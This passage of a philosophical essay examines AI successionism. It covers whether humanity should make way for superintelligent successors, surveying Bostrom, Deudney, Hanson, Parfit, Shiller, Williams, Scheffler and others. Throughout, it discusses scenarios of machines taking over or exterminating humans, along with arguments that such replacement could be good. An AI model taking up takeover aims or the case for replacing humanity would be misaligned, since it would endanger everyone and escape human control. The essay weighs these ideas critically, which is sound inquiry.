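The larger calculation gives less reason to protect humans than it first appears to. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Machines built on Earth might qualify as such life. If they killed everyone and then filled the supercluster with happy minds, the outcome could count as a success under this calculation, though whether people should see it that way is a separate question. Even someone content with that result has strong reason to go slowly, because a machine civilisation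 with no happy minds in it would lose nearly all of V.

### Is expansion itself dangerous?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks expansion into space becomes dangerous well before it requires a superintelligence. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that settling space would make humanity less safe. According to *Not so dark skies*, a defense of settlement in The Space Review, he wants people to give up on settling space, or at least put it off for several centuries.

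He expects frontiers to be violent in space, as they have been on Earth. Settlers who live far apart for long enough may become separate species with little sympathy for each other. The technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Fear of attack from space might weaken treaties on nuclear weapons and encourage a totalitarian world government. More colonies also mean more laboratories where someone might invent something terrible.

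AI makes that last worry more specific. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney thinks Earth could not stop a distant colony from building unfriendly AI. Armstrong and Sandberg unintentionally support him by describing how a group that wanted to escape could leave so fast that nobody would ever catch it. So even if only humans expanded, and Earth decided against building superintelligence, somebody else could still build one that superseded humanity.

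*Not so dark skies* objects that Deudney never compares these dangers with those of staying on Earth. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could wipe out a species confined to one planet, whereas independent settlements would survive and could repopulate Earth. Asteroids also make poor weapons, because their orbits are predictable, an attacker might have to begin years or decades ahead, and steering one into Earth is much harder than steering it away. Nuclear warheads already exist and are easier to hide. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review by another opponent, finds most of the book scholarly and accurate but complains that Deudney gives little support for his claim that his own policies would turn out better.

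The point about asteroids and the demand for a comparison are convincing. The refuge is a weaker argument for the near future, because the article says the first settlement is many decades away, and a settlement that still imports its spare parts from Earth would not last long without it. The article also suggests that even an advanced superintelligence might have difficulty crossing the vacuum between settlements. This is hard to believe, because on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures a probe could reach another galaxy. The article accepts that more settlements would mean more unknown dangers, but replies that people could have said the same about the first flint arrowheads.

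Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that either side would lose little by taking time to find out, since delaying expansion by three centuries would forfeit less than a millionth of the attainable future. If Deudney is even slightly right about the danger, the delay is worth it. If the settlers are right that a second home makes extinction less likely, waiting is the worse choice, because of the risk humanity would run during those three centuries. Neither side's case depends on a machine that could supersede humanity, and both sides have reason to fear one.

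## If machines replace us, is the expansion still ours?

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and then has no further function. Arena's *The Silicon Man* traces Musk's use of the image back to 2014, when he hoped humanity was not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence but thought it increasingly likely that it was. By 2025, he thought this increasingly looked true.

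The website of Terafab, the chip factory that two of Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas, says "We aspire to be a galactic civilization." Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) asks who this "we" is. Musk doesn't say in his post that humans must die out, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he still warns about the risks of AI. But the argument from striving depends on who "we" are, because if the drive to expand belongs to human beings, it is fulfilled only when whatever expands is in some sense us.

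### Whose success?

A bootloader succeeds by the standards of whoever wants the computer to run. Unless a god had plans for humanity, nobody intended us to produce a successor, so humanity's success depends on what human beings are trying to do.

The essayist in Arena suggests that humans might be for building superintelligence in the way that a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, even though nobody designed either for that purpose. The comparison fails because finches have such beaks only because their ancestors cracked more nuts with them and so left more young. None of our ancestors left more children because their descendants would one day build a superintelligence. The essayist also recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. These people would know their purpose, but few would regard fulfilling it as a success.

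People sometimes count a machine's journey as their own. When the Voyager 1 probe left the Sun's protective bubble in 2012, many said that "we" had reached interstellar space. That was natural, because scientists had chosen the probe's instruments and were receiving its readings. A machine that pursued its own aims and sent nothing back to us would be more like a grown child who climbs Everest without her parents.

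Credit can be hard to divide even while people are still involved. In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, which left Alpöge out. Yann LeCun questioned whether anything that still couldn't drive a car in all conditions should be called superintelligent. As people contribute less, it makes less sense to call the result theirs.

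### Are AIs our descendants?

Robin Hanson defends a literal version of Moravec's idea of "mind children" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (July 2026). He observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of even similar rivals who live alongside them, but to indulge even very different descendants. He thinks future AIs belong among our descendants.

Critics object that AIs can't be our descendants because they have no DNA. Hanson answers that the general theory of selection defines a thing's descendants as the later things that it causes and that resemble it, including in their tendency to cause more things of the same kind. Genes are one way to produce such descendants, and culture is another. Hanson thinks that culture has been the main force in human evolution for many hundreds of thousands of years, and that AIs are now inheriting it.

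He accepts some odd consequences. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they are technically the kicker's descendants. So is a novel that she writes, and so are the novels that other people write under its influence. But the pebbles share few features with her and soon stop rolling, so they aren't very valuable as descendants. Hanson says that the descendants most worth indulging have four characteristics:

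- they inherit more of our features
- they most need our support
- they do the least harm to our other descendants
- they are likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different circumstances

Hanson expects advanced AIs to do especially well by these standards. A reader's comment below the essay objects that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched meaning of "descendants". That may be right, but the word matters little, because a category that includes kicked pebbles can't by itself give anyone a reason to make way for its members. Hanson's case therefore has to rest on the four characteristics.

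He says that AIs are inheriting nearly everything about our culture that they can. That qualification weakens the claim, since a parrot also inherits as much human speech as it can. AI models do take in far more than a parrot, because developers train them on trillions of words and word fragments, from novels and textbooks to social media posts. But a model that has read a million love letters might write a beautiful one without having inherited our capacity to love.

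The machines' resemblance to us might also fade. In Hanson's model of interstellar colonists, competition leaves the frontier to those who put everything into going further, whatever their ancestors cared about. He could fairly reply that competition would do the same to our biological descendants, who may have little in common with us in a million years. That is a reason to worry about competition in both cases, but machines that redesign themselves could change much sooner.

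The need for support counts in favour of today's AIs, which depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence able to take over would no longer need people for these, so by this standard humanity would have the least reason to indulge machines once they could replace it.

Harm to other descendants is a bigger problem for Hanson, because our children and grandchildren are descendants too. A machine that killed them would fail this test as badly as possible. One that left for another galaxy without harming them would pass, but the Terrans have much less reason to fear it.

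Evolved creatures also limit how much they indulge their descendants. In 1974, the biologist Robert Trivers explained why parents and offspring quarrel, for example over weaning. A mother is equally related to all her young, so selection favours her continuing to feed one of them only while it gains more than the others lose. The young animal is half as closely related to a full sibling as to itself, so it should go on demanding milk until its siblings lose twice as much as it gains. Between those two points, the mother resists her offspring's demands. If the habits of evolved creatures are a guide to how we should treat AIs, they include refusing descendants that demand too much.

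Even if every creature shared a habit, that would only be a fact about how creatures behave. Another commenter on the essay points out that instinct and tradition lead people to care about human descendants, and that Hanson doesn't explain why this concern should extend to AIs just because the same word is used for both. Adoption might support his case, because adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. But their love comes from raising the child, and the years they spend together matter more than inheritance of any kind. A man who learns that he has a grown son he has never met may want to meet him, but he has no obligation to give the son his house.

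### Children and their parents

Children eventually replace their parents, but normally because the parents grow old and die. A child depends on its parents for many years, then usually lives alongside them for decades as an equal, subject to the same laws and about as strong as other people. Parents who expect to die before their children have not agreed to let the children hasten their deaths.

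A machine that took over within the next few decades would displace living people and their children, including many people who had no part in making it. Most parents would give up a lot for a new baby, but they wouldn't have one if there were a serious risk that it would kill their other children.

De Garis says that artilects might respect human beings as their parents, but that nobody could be certain of it. He compares how they might treat us with how people treat mosquitoes. A mosquito consists of billions of cells and is far more intricate than anything twentieth-century engineers could build, yet people swat it without a thought. The comparison shows that an intelligent creature can know how remarkable another creature is and kill it anyway, though it doesn't show that artilects would be ungrateful, because mosquitoes are not our parents.

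The essayist in Arena thinks people "bootload" for each other all the time. The immigrants who came through Ellis Island left their old cultures behind to give their children a better life, and early scientists made discoveries that improved the lives of billions of people they would never meet. These examples show that people can count something as their own success even if they won't live to enjoy it, but in both cases other human beings enjoyed it. The immigrants' departure also didn't endanger everyone who stayed in the old country.

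### Joining the machines

Transhumanists would avoid the problem of descendants by becoming the machines themselves. Sam Altman also used the bootloader image in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with it. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everybody would be better off on one team. He believed that the merge had already begun, because phones were directing what people did and search engines were determining what they thought.

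He said the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a really close friendship with a chatbot. But a chatbot friend would leave a person as mortal and as easy to outwit as before. Electrodes might give people more of the machines' abilities, but they wouldn't guarantee a single team, since humans belong to one species and still fight wars.

Uploading would go much further by copying a person's mind into a computer. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, though he called this the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge. He later signed up with Nectome, a startup that hopes to digitise its customers' brains after they die. His recent statements are milder. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools to "augment and elevate people" instead of entities to replace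 them. His company Merge Labs works on brain-computer interfaces, and The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* describes it as a rival to Musk's Neuralink.

In *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, de Garis (2012) argues that transhumanists badly underestimate what they would be merging with. He says a cubic millimetre of sand, at one bit per atom, could in principle do a quintillion (10¹⁸) times as much computing as a human brain. If the grain's work corresponded to all the time since the Big Bang, the brain's would correspond to less than half a second. His artilect would be the size of an asteroid, so he expects the original "I" to be swamped.

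These figures describe what physics might allow, and a large share of the computing isn't necessarily a large share of the control. The hypothalamus is well under one per cent of the human brain, yet it regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. A small human part might similarly set the goals for an enormous machine. But de Garis also expects artilects to think at least a million times faster than people, so for every second the human part spent on a decision, the rest would have the equivalent of at least eleven and a half days to think. The human part could hardly supervise something that fast, and might have about as much influence as a distant ancestor.

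Someone who heard de Garis speak in Melbourne wrote to him that artilects might gradually become part of human life, until "they become us and we become them" and people realise that having a human body was never very important to being human. De Garis replied that most mothers would be repelled by the idea of a modified baby, and that distrust of the Cyborgs would lead to war. He may be right about the mothers, but their revulsion wouldn't show that the modified child was no longer human.

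### Does it have to be the same person?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said that a person is "a software program" with no backup. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the remark and adds that nobody knows how to collect the memories from a living brain. If Kurzweil is right, someone whose program moved to better hardware would survive the move. But a program can run on two computers at once. If a company made two uploads of the same woman, they would soon have different experiences and become two people. She can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to say she is one rather than the other.

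The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such cases show that identity is not what matters in survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons moving each half of his brain into a different body, with each half able to carry on his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, he would have survived. It would be very strange if the success of the second operation amounted to his death. So although neither person is Parfit, he has most of what he could want from survival.

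What matters, in his view, is how a person's mental life at one time is related to mental life at a later time. He distinguished two relations:

- *Connectedness* consists of direct links. For example, someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief or a trait of character. People are strongly connected from one day to the next if at least half as many links hold as in nearly everyone's ordinary life.
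- *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of ninety can be continuous with a girl of six whose life she barely remembers.

Parfit did not require the psychological links to have their normal cause, a living brain, so silicon would be no obstacle. But an upload would have to keep a particular person's memories, intentions and character, and presumably be conscious, because without consciousness there would be no mental life to continue.

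A gradual merger could preserve continuity and still lose most of the person. Suppose enhancement destroys 1% of someone's remaining links each month. Each step is small enough to keep the chain intact, but only about 30% of the original links remain after ten years, and about 0.2% after fifty. Parfit thought connectedness mattered as well as continuity, so on his view the original person would still have a fair amount of what matters after ten years, but almost none after fifty.

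This suggests a better test than de Garis's ratio of atoms to neurons: whether a person's old memories and intentions still affect what she does after her mind has grown. If they do, her enlarged mind preserves what matters. Growth doesn't have to break any of these links. Somebody who learned a thousand languages could still remember her first day at school and want to keep a promise to her brother.

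A machine built from scratch would fail the test, even if it had read everything people ever wrote, because it wouldn't be continuous with any of those people. It might have learned about a wedding from the bride's diary, but it wouldn't remember getting married.

Parfit compared persons to nations, which can last for centuries although all their citizens die. A Cosmist might extend the comparison to humanity and suggest that it could last in the same way, with machines as its later citizens. But if invaders killed everyone in Portugal, then learned Portuguese and came to love Portuguese poetry, the literature would survive, and hardly anyone would say that the nation had. A nation normally lasts because newcomers join the people already there. Machines that lived among human beings for several centuries might continue humanity in this sense, but machines that exterminated humanity would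 be like the invaders.

### Would changing everyone end humanity?

The philosopher Émile Torres denies that merger would save humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes two groups in Silicon Valley. AI successionists want to build autonomous machines that would displace people like an invasive species on an island. The larger group wants posthumans to be transformed human beings. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because *Homo sapiens* would disappear either way. Truthdig applies the same reasoning to Altman's merge and concludes that for him "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct."

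Transhumanists reply that chosen change isn't extinction. They can say that extinction is terrible because people die and lose their futures, and that nobody would lose a future if everyone chose to become digital and nobody died in the process. Palaeontologists similarly distinguish between a species whose members all die without offspring, as the dodo did, and one whose descendants change so much that scientists give them a new name. They call the second case pseudoextinction, and it need not harm any individual animal.

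This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that transformation would be exactly as bad as slaughter, but it doesn't show that nothing would be lost. Many people value things that only creatures with bodies can do, such as giving birth or growing old with someone, and a digital species would do none of them. Some philosophers would dismiss special concern for our own species as speciesism, but they would need a separate argument for that.

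The transhumanist reply also depends on the change being a real choice. In his essay, Altman argues that people should merge with machines because superhuman AI is coming and will otherwise compete with them for dominance, but his own company is trying to build that AI. People might be wise to merge under that threat, but they would hardly be choosing freely if the person urging them to merge was helping to create the threat.

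Many would refuse to be uploaded. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, claims that almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want digital posthumans to take over. This must be an exaggeration, since about half the people in de Garis's audiences vote for building artilects. But even if only a few per cent of humanity objected, that would be hundreds of millions of people.

Some transhumanists hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that posthumans and ordinary humans could both have a future. Torres finds this implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans could use. But a species can survive without being useful to a more powerful one. People now protect mountain gorillas, and their numbers have grown, though there are only a little over a thousand of them, living where people have left room. Posthumans who had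 once been people might at least have parents or old friends among the humans, unlike machines built from scratch.

### Where the line could go

The possible successors range from people much like us to machines that have nothing to do with us. The table shows how three of the views apply to them.

| Who expands | Is it still our species, as Torres sees it? | Does what matters in survival continue, on Parfit's view? | Are they descendants worth indulging, by Hanson's standards? |
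|---|---|---|---|
| People whom medicine has made healthier and longer-lived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People with implants that do some of their thinking | Not if the change is radical | Yes, if their memories and aims last | Yes |
| Uploads of particular people | No | Yes, if the copies are good and conscious | Yes, if they spare our other descendants |
| Asteroid-sized minds that began as people | No | Less and less as the old links disappear | Yes, on the same condition |
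| New machines that learned from human culture | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Machines that people built but that learned nothing from them | No | No | Hardly more than the pebbles |

The Terrans in de Garis's paper draw the line early, somewhere among people with implants, and the thought of their children becoming artilects horrifies them. Torres must draw it at uploading or earlier. Parfit's view has no sharp line because connectedness comes in degrees, and Hanson would exclude very little before the last row.

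The biggest change for the argument from striving is the step from asteroid-sized minds to new machines. Somebody who wants to see Alpha Centauri and travels there as an upload may get what she wanted, if the upload preserves enough of her. The same could perhaps be true of an enormous mind that still remembered wanting to go. If a new machine goes instead, she can be proud of having helped build it, if she is still alive, but her wish to see the star remains unfulfilled.

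Musk may not care much whether humans built the machines that replace us. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he got the impression from the interview that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If so, conscious, intelligent machines built by aliens would satisfy him just as well, even though their expansion would not be a success for humanity.

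## Is it a prejudice to want humanity to continue?

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Scott Alexander repeats this account from Business Insider in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). If Page was right, people who object to AI successors because they want humanity to continue are making the same kind of mistake as racists.

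According to *Science and Speciesism*, Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. Singer defines it as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He was objecting to how people treat animals. He thinks the same pain matters equally whether a pig or a person feels it.

This principle is hard to reject for machines. If a digital mind could suffer, running on silicon wouldn't make torturing it acceptable. But Page's argument needs more than equal consideration. We can give pigs' interests their full weight without having to remove people to make room for more pigs. Page would also have to show that a world of machines would be better than one that still had people in it.

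### Making room for better lives

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), tries to show exactly that. He argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that Earth's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
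2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that keep human beings alive would produce more well-being if they went to artificial creatures.

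Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children in each generation, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do it.

The argument, like de Garis's story about the bacteria, doesn't depend on a human drive for expansion, and the successors would never have to leave Earth. A Cosmist who adopts it can drop the claims about curiosity and Everest but must accept Shiller's conditions. The argument doesn't support risking a war that would kill billions, as de Garis was prepared to do.

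The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Shiller derives it from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves slightly by doing far greater harm to future generations, for instance by heating the planet. A policy on that scale affects who meets whom and when they have children. The people who later suffer from it would not have existed without it, so it hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. He therefore sees no good reason to avoid the worse future when it comes from pollution but not when it comes from continuing the human race.

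This reasoning has awkward consequences within our own species. Suppose two families share an island with little farmland. One family's children will inherit a painful disease but still have lives worth living, while the other's will be healthy. Shiller's principle seems to give the first family a reason to stay childless and leave its fields to the neighbours. He could reply that this would be too great a sacrifice for the family, and he does say that individuals may be entitled to make such decisions themselves under a right to reproductive autonomy. But then he has to explain why the end of humanity would be a small sacrifice. He thinks it could be small because the last generations could live in comfort, which assumes that people have little at stake in the human future beyond their own comfort.

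Shiller also considers whether people could improve themselves instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to design new creatures than to repair old ones, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to fix. Alexander finds some evidence for a similar view in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing.

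Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. His reasoning therefore supports a much smaller humanity at least as well as no humanity. He also thinks the more drastic conclusion that people should eliminate all animal life to make room for artificial creatures is about as plausible, and Tsiolkovsky's gardeners would have agreed. Shiller accepts that a reader may take the whole argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion.

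### The human point of view

Successionists often ask people to take a cosmic view of their own extinction. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports a conversation after Faggella's New York symposium in which a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

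In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people who feel insignificant beside the universe are confused. They think human life fails a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test. Williams cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was less impressed than some of his friends by the size of the universe. Williams's point also answers de Garis's "big picture" argument, because a human life isn't trivial to the person living it, and there is no cosmic standard by which to judge it trivial.

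On Williams's view, preferring human beings requires only the belief that they are more important *to us*, not that they are more important from a cosmic point of view. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams asks critics who say we should care about those qualities rather than about species why the qualities matter. If the answer is that we value them, we value human beings too. If the answer is that the universe is simply better with them in it, the critic is again relying on the cosmic point of view.

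Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study human history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. He thinks people who have given up all loyalty to their species might have to help the aliens, and he asks, "Which side are you on?" Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would decide to remove us, but he would accept it if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

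Alexander has a similar example, in which scientists discover an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humans to defeat it. His reason is that the aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property, and such rights could protect aliens from humans too. This argument justifies resisting an invasion without appealing to species loyalty. But it doesn't answer Shiller, who wouldn't force anybody, so Shiller's opponents still need something like Williams's view.

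### Would loyalty excuse racism?

The obvious worry about Williams is that a racist could use the same defence. Williams points out that few racists were content to say only "he's black". Once they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence and morals, which helped to keep the system going. People who prefer humans don't usually offer further reasons of this kind. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that this only describes how racists happened to behave, and that a racist could also treat race as a basic loyalty. Grau defends Williams by saying that he was describing how prejudices have actually worked, and notes that Williams didn't think the difference proved his case.

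Savulescu seems to have the stronger argument. A racist who dropped the false science and said only "they aren't my people" would still be wrong to keep people of other races out of a hospital. Williams also relies on the fact that no other animal can ask us to justify ourselves, but an AI could.

But loyalty to a group can mean defending it without claiming a right to rule others. Williams observes that many people who distrust group loyalty in the powerful accept it, up to a point, in the weak. As Alexander says, nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Humans would be weaker than a superintelligence, so their loyalty could justify refusing to make way for it, though it wouldn't justify cruelty to machines they controlled. This defence works, but it depends on a principle of fairness between groups as well as on loyalty.

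Savulescu also asks us to suppose we learned that half the people we know are made of silicon. Most of us probably wouldn't care very much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that "human being" isn't a genetic term in everyday use, and that the silicon neighbours would count as human in the sense that matters. This answer defends Williams's position against the example, but if silicon neighbours can belong to humanity, perhaps an AI that had grown up among people could too.

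Williams's view can't show that everyone ought to be loyal to humanity. Grau thinks Williams would have no real argument with someone who valued rationality or sentience but not humanity as such, and would only point out that this person's values had no firmer foundation than anyone else's. De Garis can therefore still prefer artilects, but he can't accuse people who prefer their own species of misunderstanding their place in the universe.

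### Keeping what is already here

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a different reason to refuse a better replacement. He defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could take its place. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount or type of value in it. People may value it as the particular thing it is, as villagers might if they turned down an architect's offer to replace their medieval church with a finer one. They may also value it because of its relation to them. Parents would not be tempted to exchange their daughter for a happier, cleverer child, and they would be right.

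Shiller's argument assumes that value is always replaceable. He asks what humans have that artificial creatures couldn't have to a greater degree, and finds no good answer. On Cohen's view, this is the wrong question to ask about the church or the daughter, and perhaps about humanity.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want the best outcome can accommodate many such examples by counting historical significance as a kind of value. They would then choose the old church over the new one because seven centuries of weddings and funerals make it more valuable. Humanity's long history would count in its favor too, but if history is only one value among others, a sufficiently wonderful replacement could still be more valuable.

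Shiller's plan destroys no existing person, so it is also unclear what Cohen's bias would protect from it. Everyone alive today will die anyway, and the people of the twenty-third century don't exist yet, so they can't be preserved. A defender of Cohen has to say that humanity is a valuable thing in addition to its individual members. This is plausible, since a language can die out without anyone killing its speakers, and people who love the language would reasonably regret that even if their grandchildren spoke a more useful one.

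Cohen's bias might rule out too much. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether it also counts against human enhancement. If it forbade every change to anything valuable, people couldn't repair a church roof. But a bias need not forbid all change. Villagers could install heating in their church and still care about it. A transhumanist could similarly hope to improve humanity while keeping it, whereas Shiller's plan would not keep it.

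### The people who come after us

Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that living people have a large stake in the human future. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would be profoundly dismayed, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives, and that few would try to work out whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all suffering.

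Much of what they did every day might also seem pointless. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer may know that success is decades away and would mostly benefit people not yet born. If no more people will be born, she has far less reason to continue her work. Scheffler thinks the same is true of much other research, of political campaigns, and of attempts to protect the environment.

Part of the dismay is horror at the violent deaths of friends and children. Scheffler removes that horror in a variant based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone becomes infertile. He thinks most of the dismay would remain. This scenario is close to what Shiller recommends, except that Shiller's last generation chooses it and leaves artificial successors behind. If Scheffler is right, the loss to the living could be very large, and Shiller's principle applies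 only when that loss is comparatively small.

Whether machines could prevent that loss depends on what the living need from the people who come after them. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* mentions that Scheffler considers robot caregivers and thinks they would not be enough. But caring for people is different from carrying on their work, as an heir would.

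In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher thinks suitable machines could be our heirs. He accepts that people need others to come after them, but denies that these have to be members of *Homo sapiens*. Those successors would have to see the world much as we do, share much of our framework of values and pursue similar plans. Artificial offspring could also be hardier than children, so he thinks they might give us a better chance of having any successors.

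This is persuasive for some projects. A mathematician might be glad that machines would still be working on her conjecture in a thousand years. A cancer researcher would get less from them, because Danaher wants artificial offspring to be free of many human diseases, so they would have no use for her cure. Someone who has spent her life keeping a village choir going might want people to sing in it. The more closely the machines resembled us, the more projects they could continue, but machines like us in nearly every respect would not offer the enormous improvement that Shiller promises.

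Danaher admits that his argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share Scheffler's reactions. Scheffler says his "we" covers only people who have the attitudes he describes, however many people that is. The researcher at the symposium was cheerful about extinction, so he may not be one of them. Scheffler also accepts that human life will end eventually. If people can find their work worthwhile despite knowing this, they may not need humanity to last forever, and being replaced by machines over ten thousand years might hardly trouble them.

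Scheffler (2018) adds in a later book, *Why worry about future generations?*, that people have reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity for wanting the chain of human generations to continue. Love is the hardest of these reasons for a machine to satisfy, because someone who loves her own family does not usually want its house to go to a more deserving family.

### Would anyone be there?

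Shiller's first premise assumes that the successors will be conscious. If they feel nothing, they have no well-being, and his argument gives people no reason to step aside for them. Alexander says that if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, this would be a loss, "maybe a total loss".

Alexander describes two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, quarrel about politics, put up monuments to great robots of the past and make art that humans couldn't follow, as a caveman couldn't follow *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious machine that wants only paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and lists what would make him more willing to accept a successor:

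- **Consciousness.** It may come with any sufficiently clever processing of information, or only with a few unusual kinds.
- **Individuality.** He would prefer many distinct individuals to a hive mind, and is unsure which of these a million copies of one AI model would be.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Even the paperclip machine would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. It would have no such use for music.

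Consciousness seems to be the most important of these. A single vast mind that enjoyed its existence would be someone, even without friends, in a way that a million individuals that felt nothing would not. Art is valuable partly because someone makes it or hears it, so an unconscious orchestra with no one listening wouldn't add much.

Unfortunately, it is also the item builders are least able to check. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories of consciousness, published a test of two of them in *Nature*. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends, roughly, on how tightly the physical parts of a system affect each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, it depends on information being available throughout the brain. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they viewed images, and the results challenged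 important predictions of both theories.

The two theories also disagree about machines. Integrated information theory implies that a superintelligence running on an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however intelligently it behaved, whereas a workspace theorist can allow that it might be conscious if it ran the right program. Scientists can't yet decide between such theories even for humans, who can report what they see.

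The value of replacing humans depends heavily on how likely the machines are to be conscious. Suppose artificial lives would be ten times as good as human lives if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Replacing humans would then halve the expected value of the future if the chance of consciousness were 5%, and double it if the chance were 20%. Even at 20%, there would be an 80% chance that nobody was left to enjoy anything. Since waiting loses little by Bostrom's reckoning and extinction is permanent, even someone with no loyalty to humanity should want to find out whether the machines are conscious before replacing humans.

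Chakrabarti (2025) addresses a similar argument to the machines, in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. Most of the reasons in the letter, which updates a 2023 version, are meant not to favour humans. It argues that an AI that spares people keeps its options open, because it may later discover reasons for wanting them alive. It also argues that if conscious beings matter more than unconscious ones, an AI should let humans survive until they have created conscious superintelligences. Chakrabarti calls the letter probably quixotic. Unlike the reasons that Williams, Cohen and Scheffler give, its argument from consciousness would no longer apply once those superintelligences existed.

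### Humanism in 2026

In spring 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about humanity in the age of AI. Vox quotes his call "to remain profoundly human" when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity. Coffey (2026), in *The Future Belongs to Those Who Resist It*, says the encyclical's main text opens with two biblical images of building, one of the ambitious Tower of Babel and one much humbler and more uncertain. She finds the encyclical inspiring but thinks its focus on war, unemployment and oligarchy misses a more insidious danger, that AI will turn human experience into "slop".

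Catholic teaching holds that God made people in his own image, so the Pope can appeal to a cosmic justification for valuing humanity that Williams thought nobody needed. People who don't share the Pope's faith need a humanism that doesn't depend on it.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, wants to develop one. Like Williams, she holds that value is always value *to someone*, and adds that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe would prefer machines. But a conscious machine could say the same about itself, so her reply doesn't show that human lives would matter more than the machine's life.

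Samuel also criticises the Pope's humanism. She takes it to accept technology that cures disease but reject technology that augments the species. She doesn't think this can guide people for long, because human beings have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed their diet, which reshaped their jaws. The line between cure and augmentation is also hard to draw. A vaccine prevents disease by giving a healthy person an immunity she wasn't born with.

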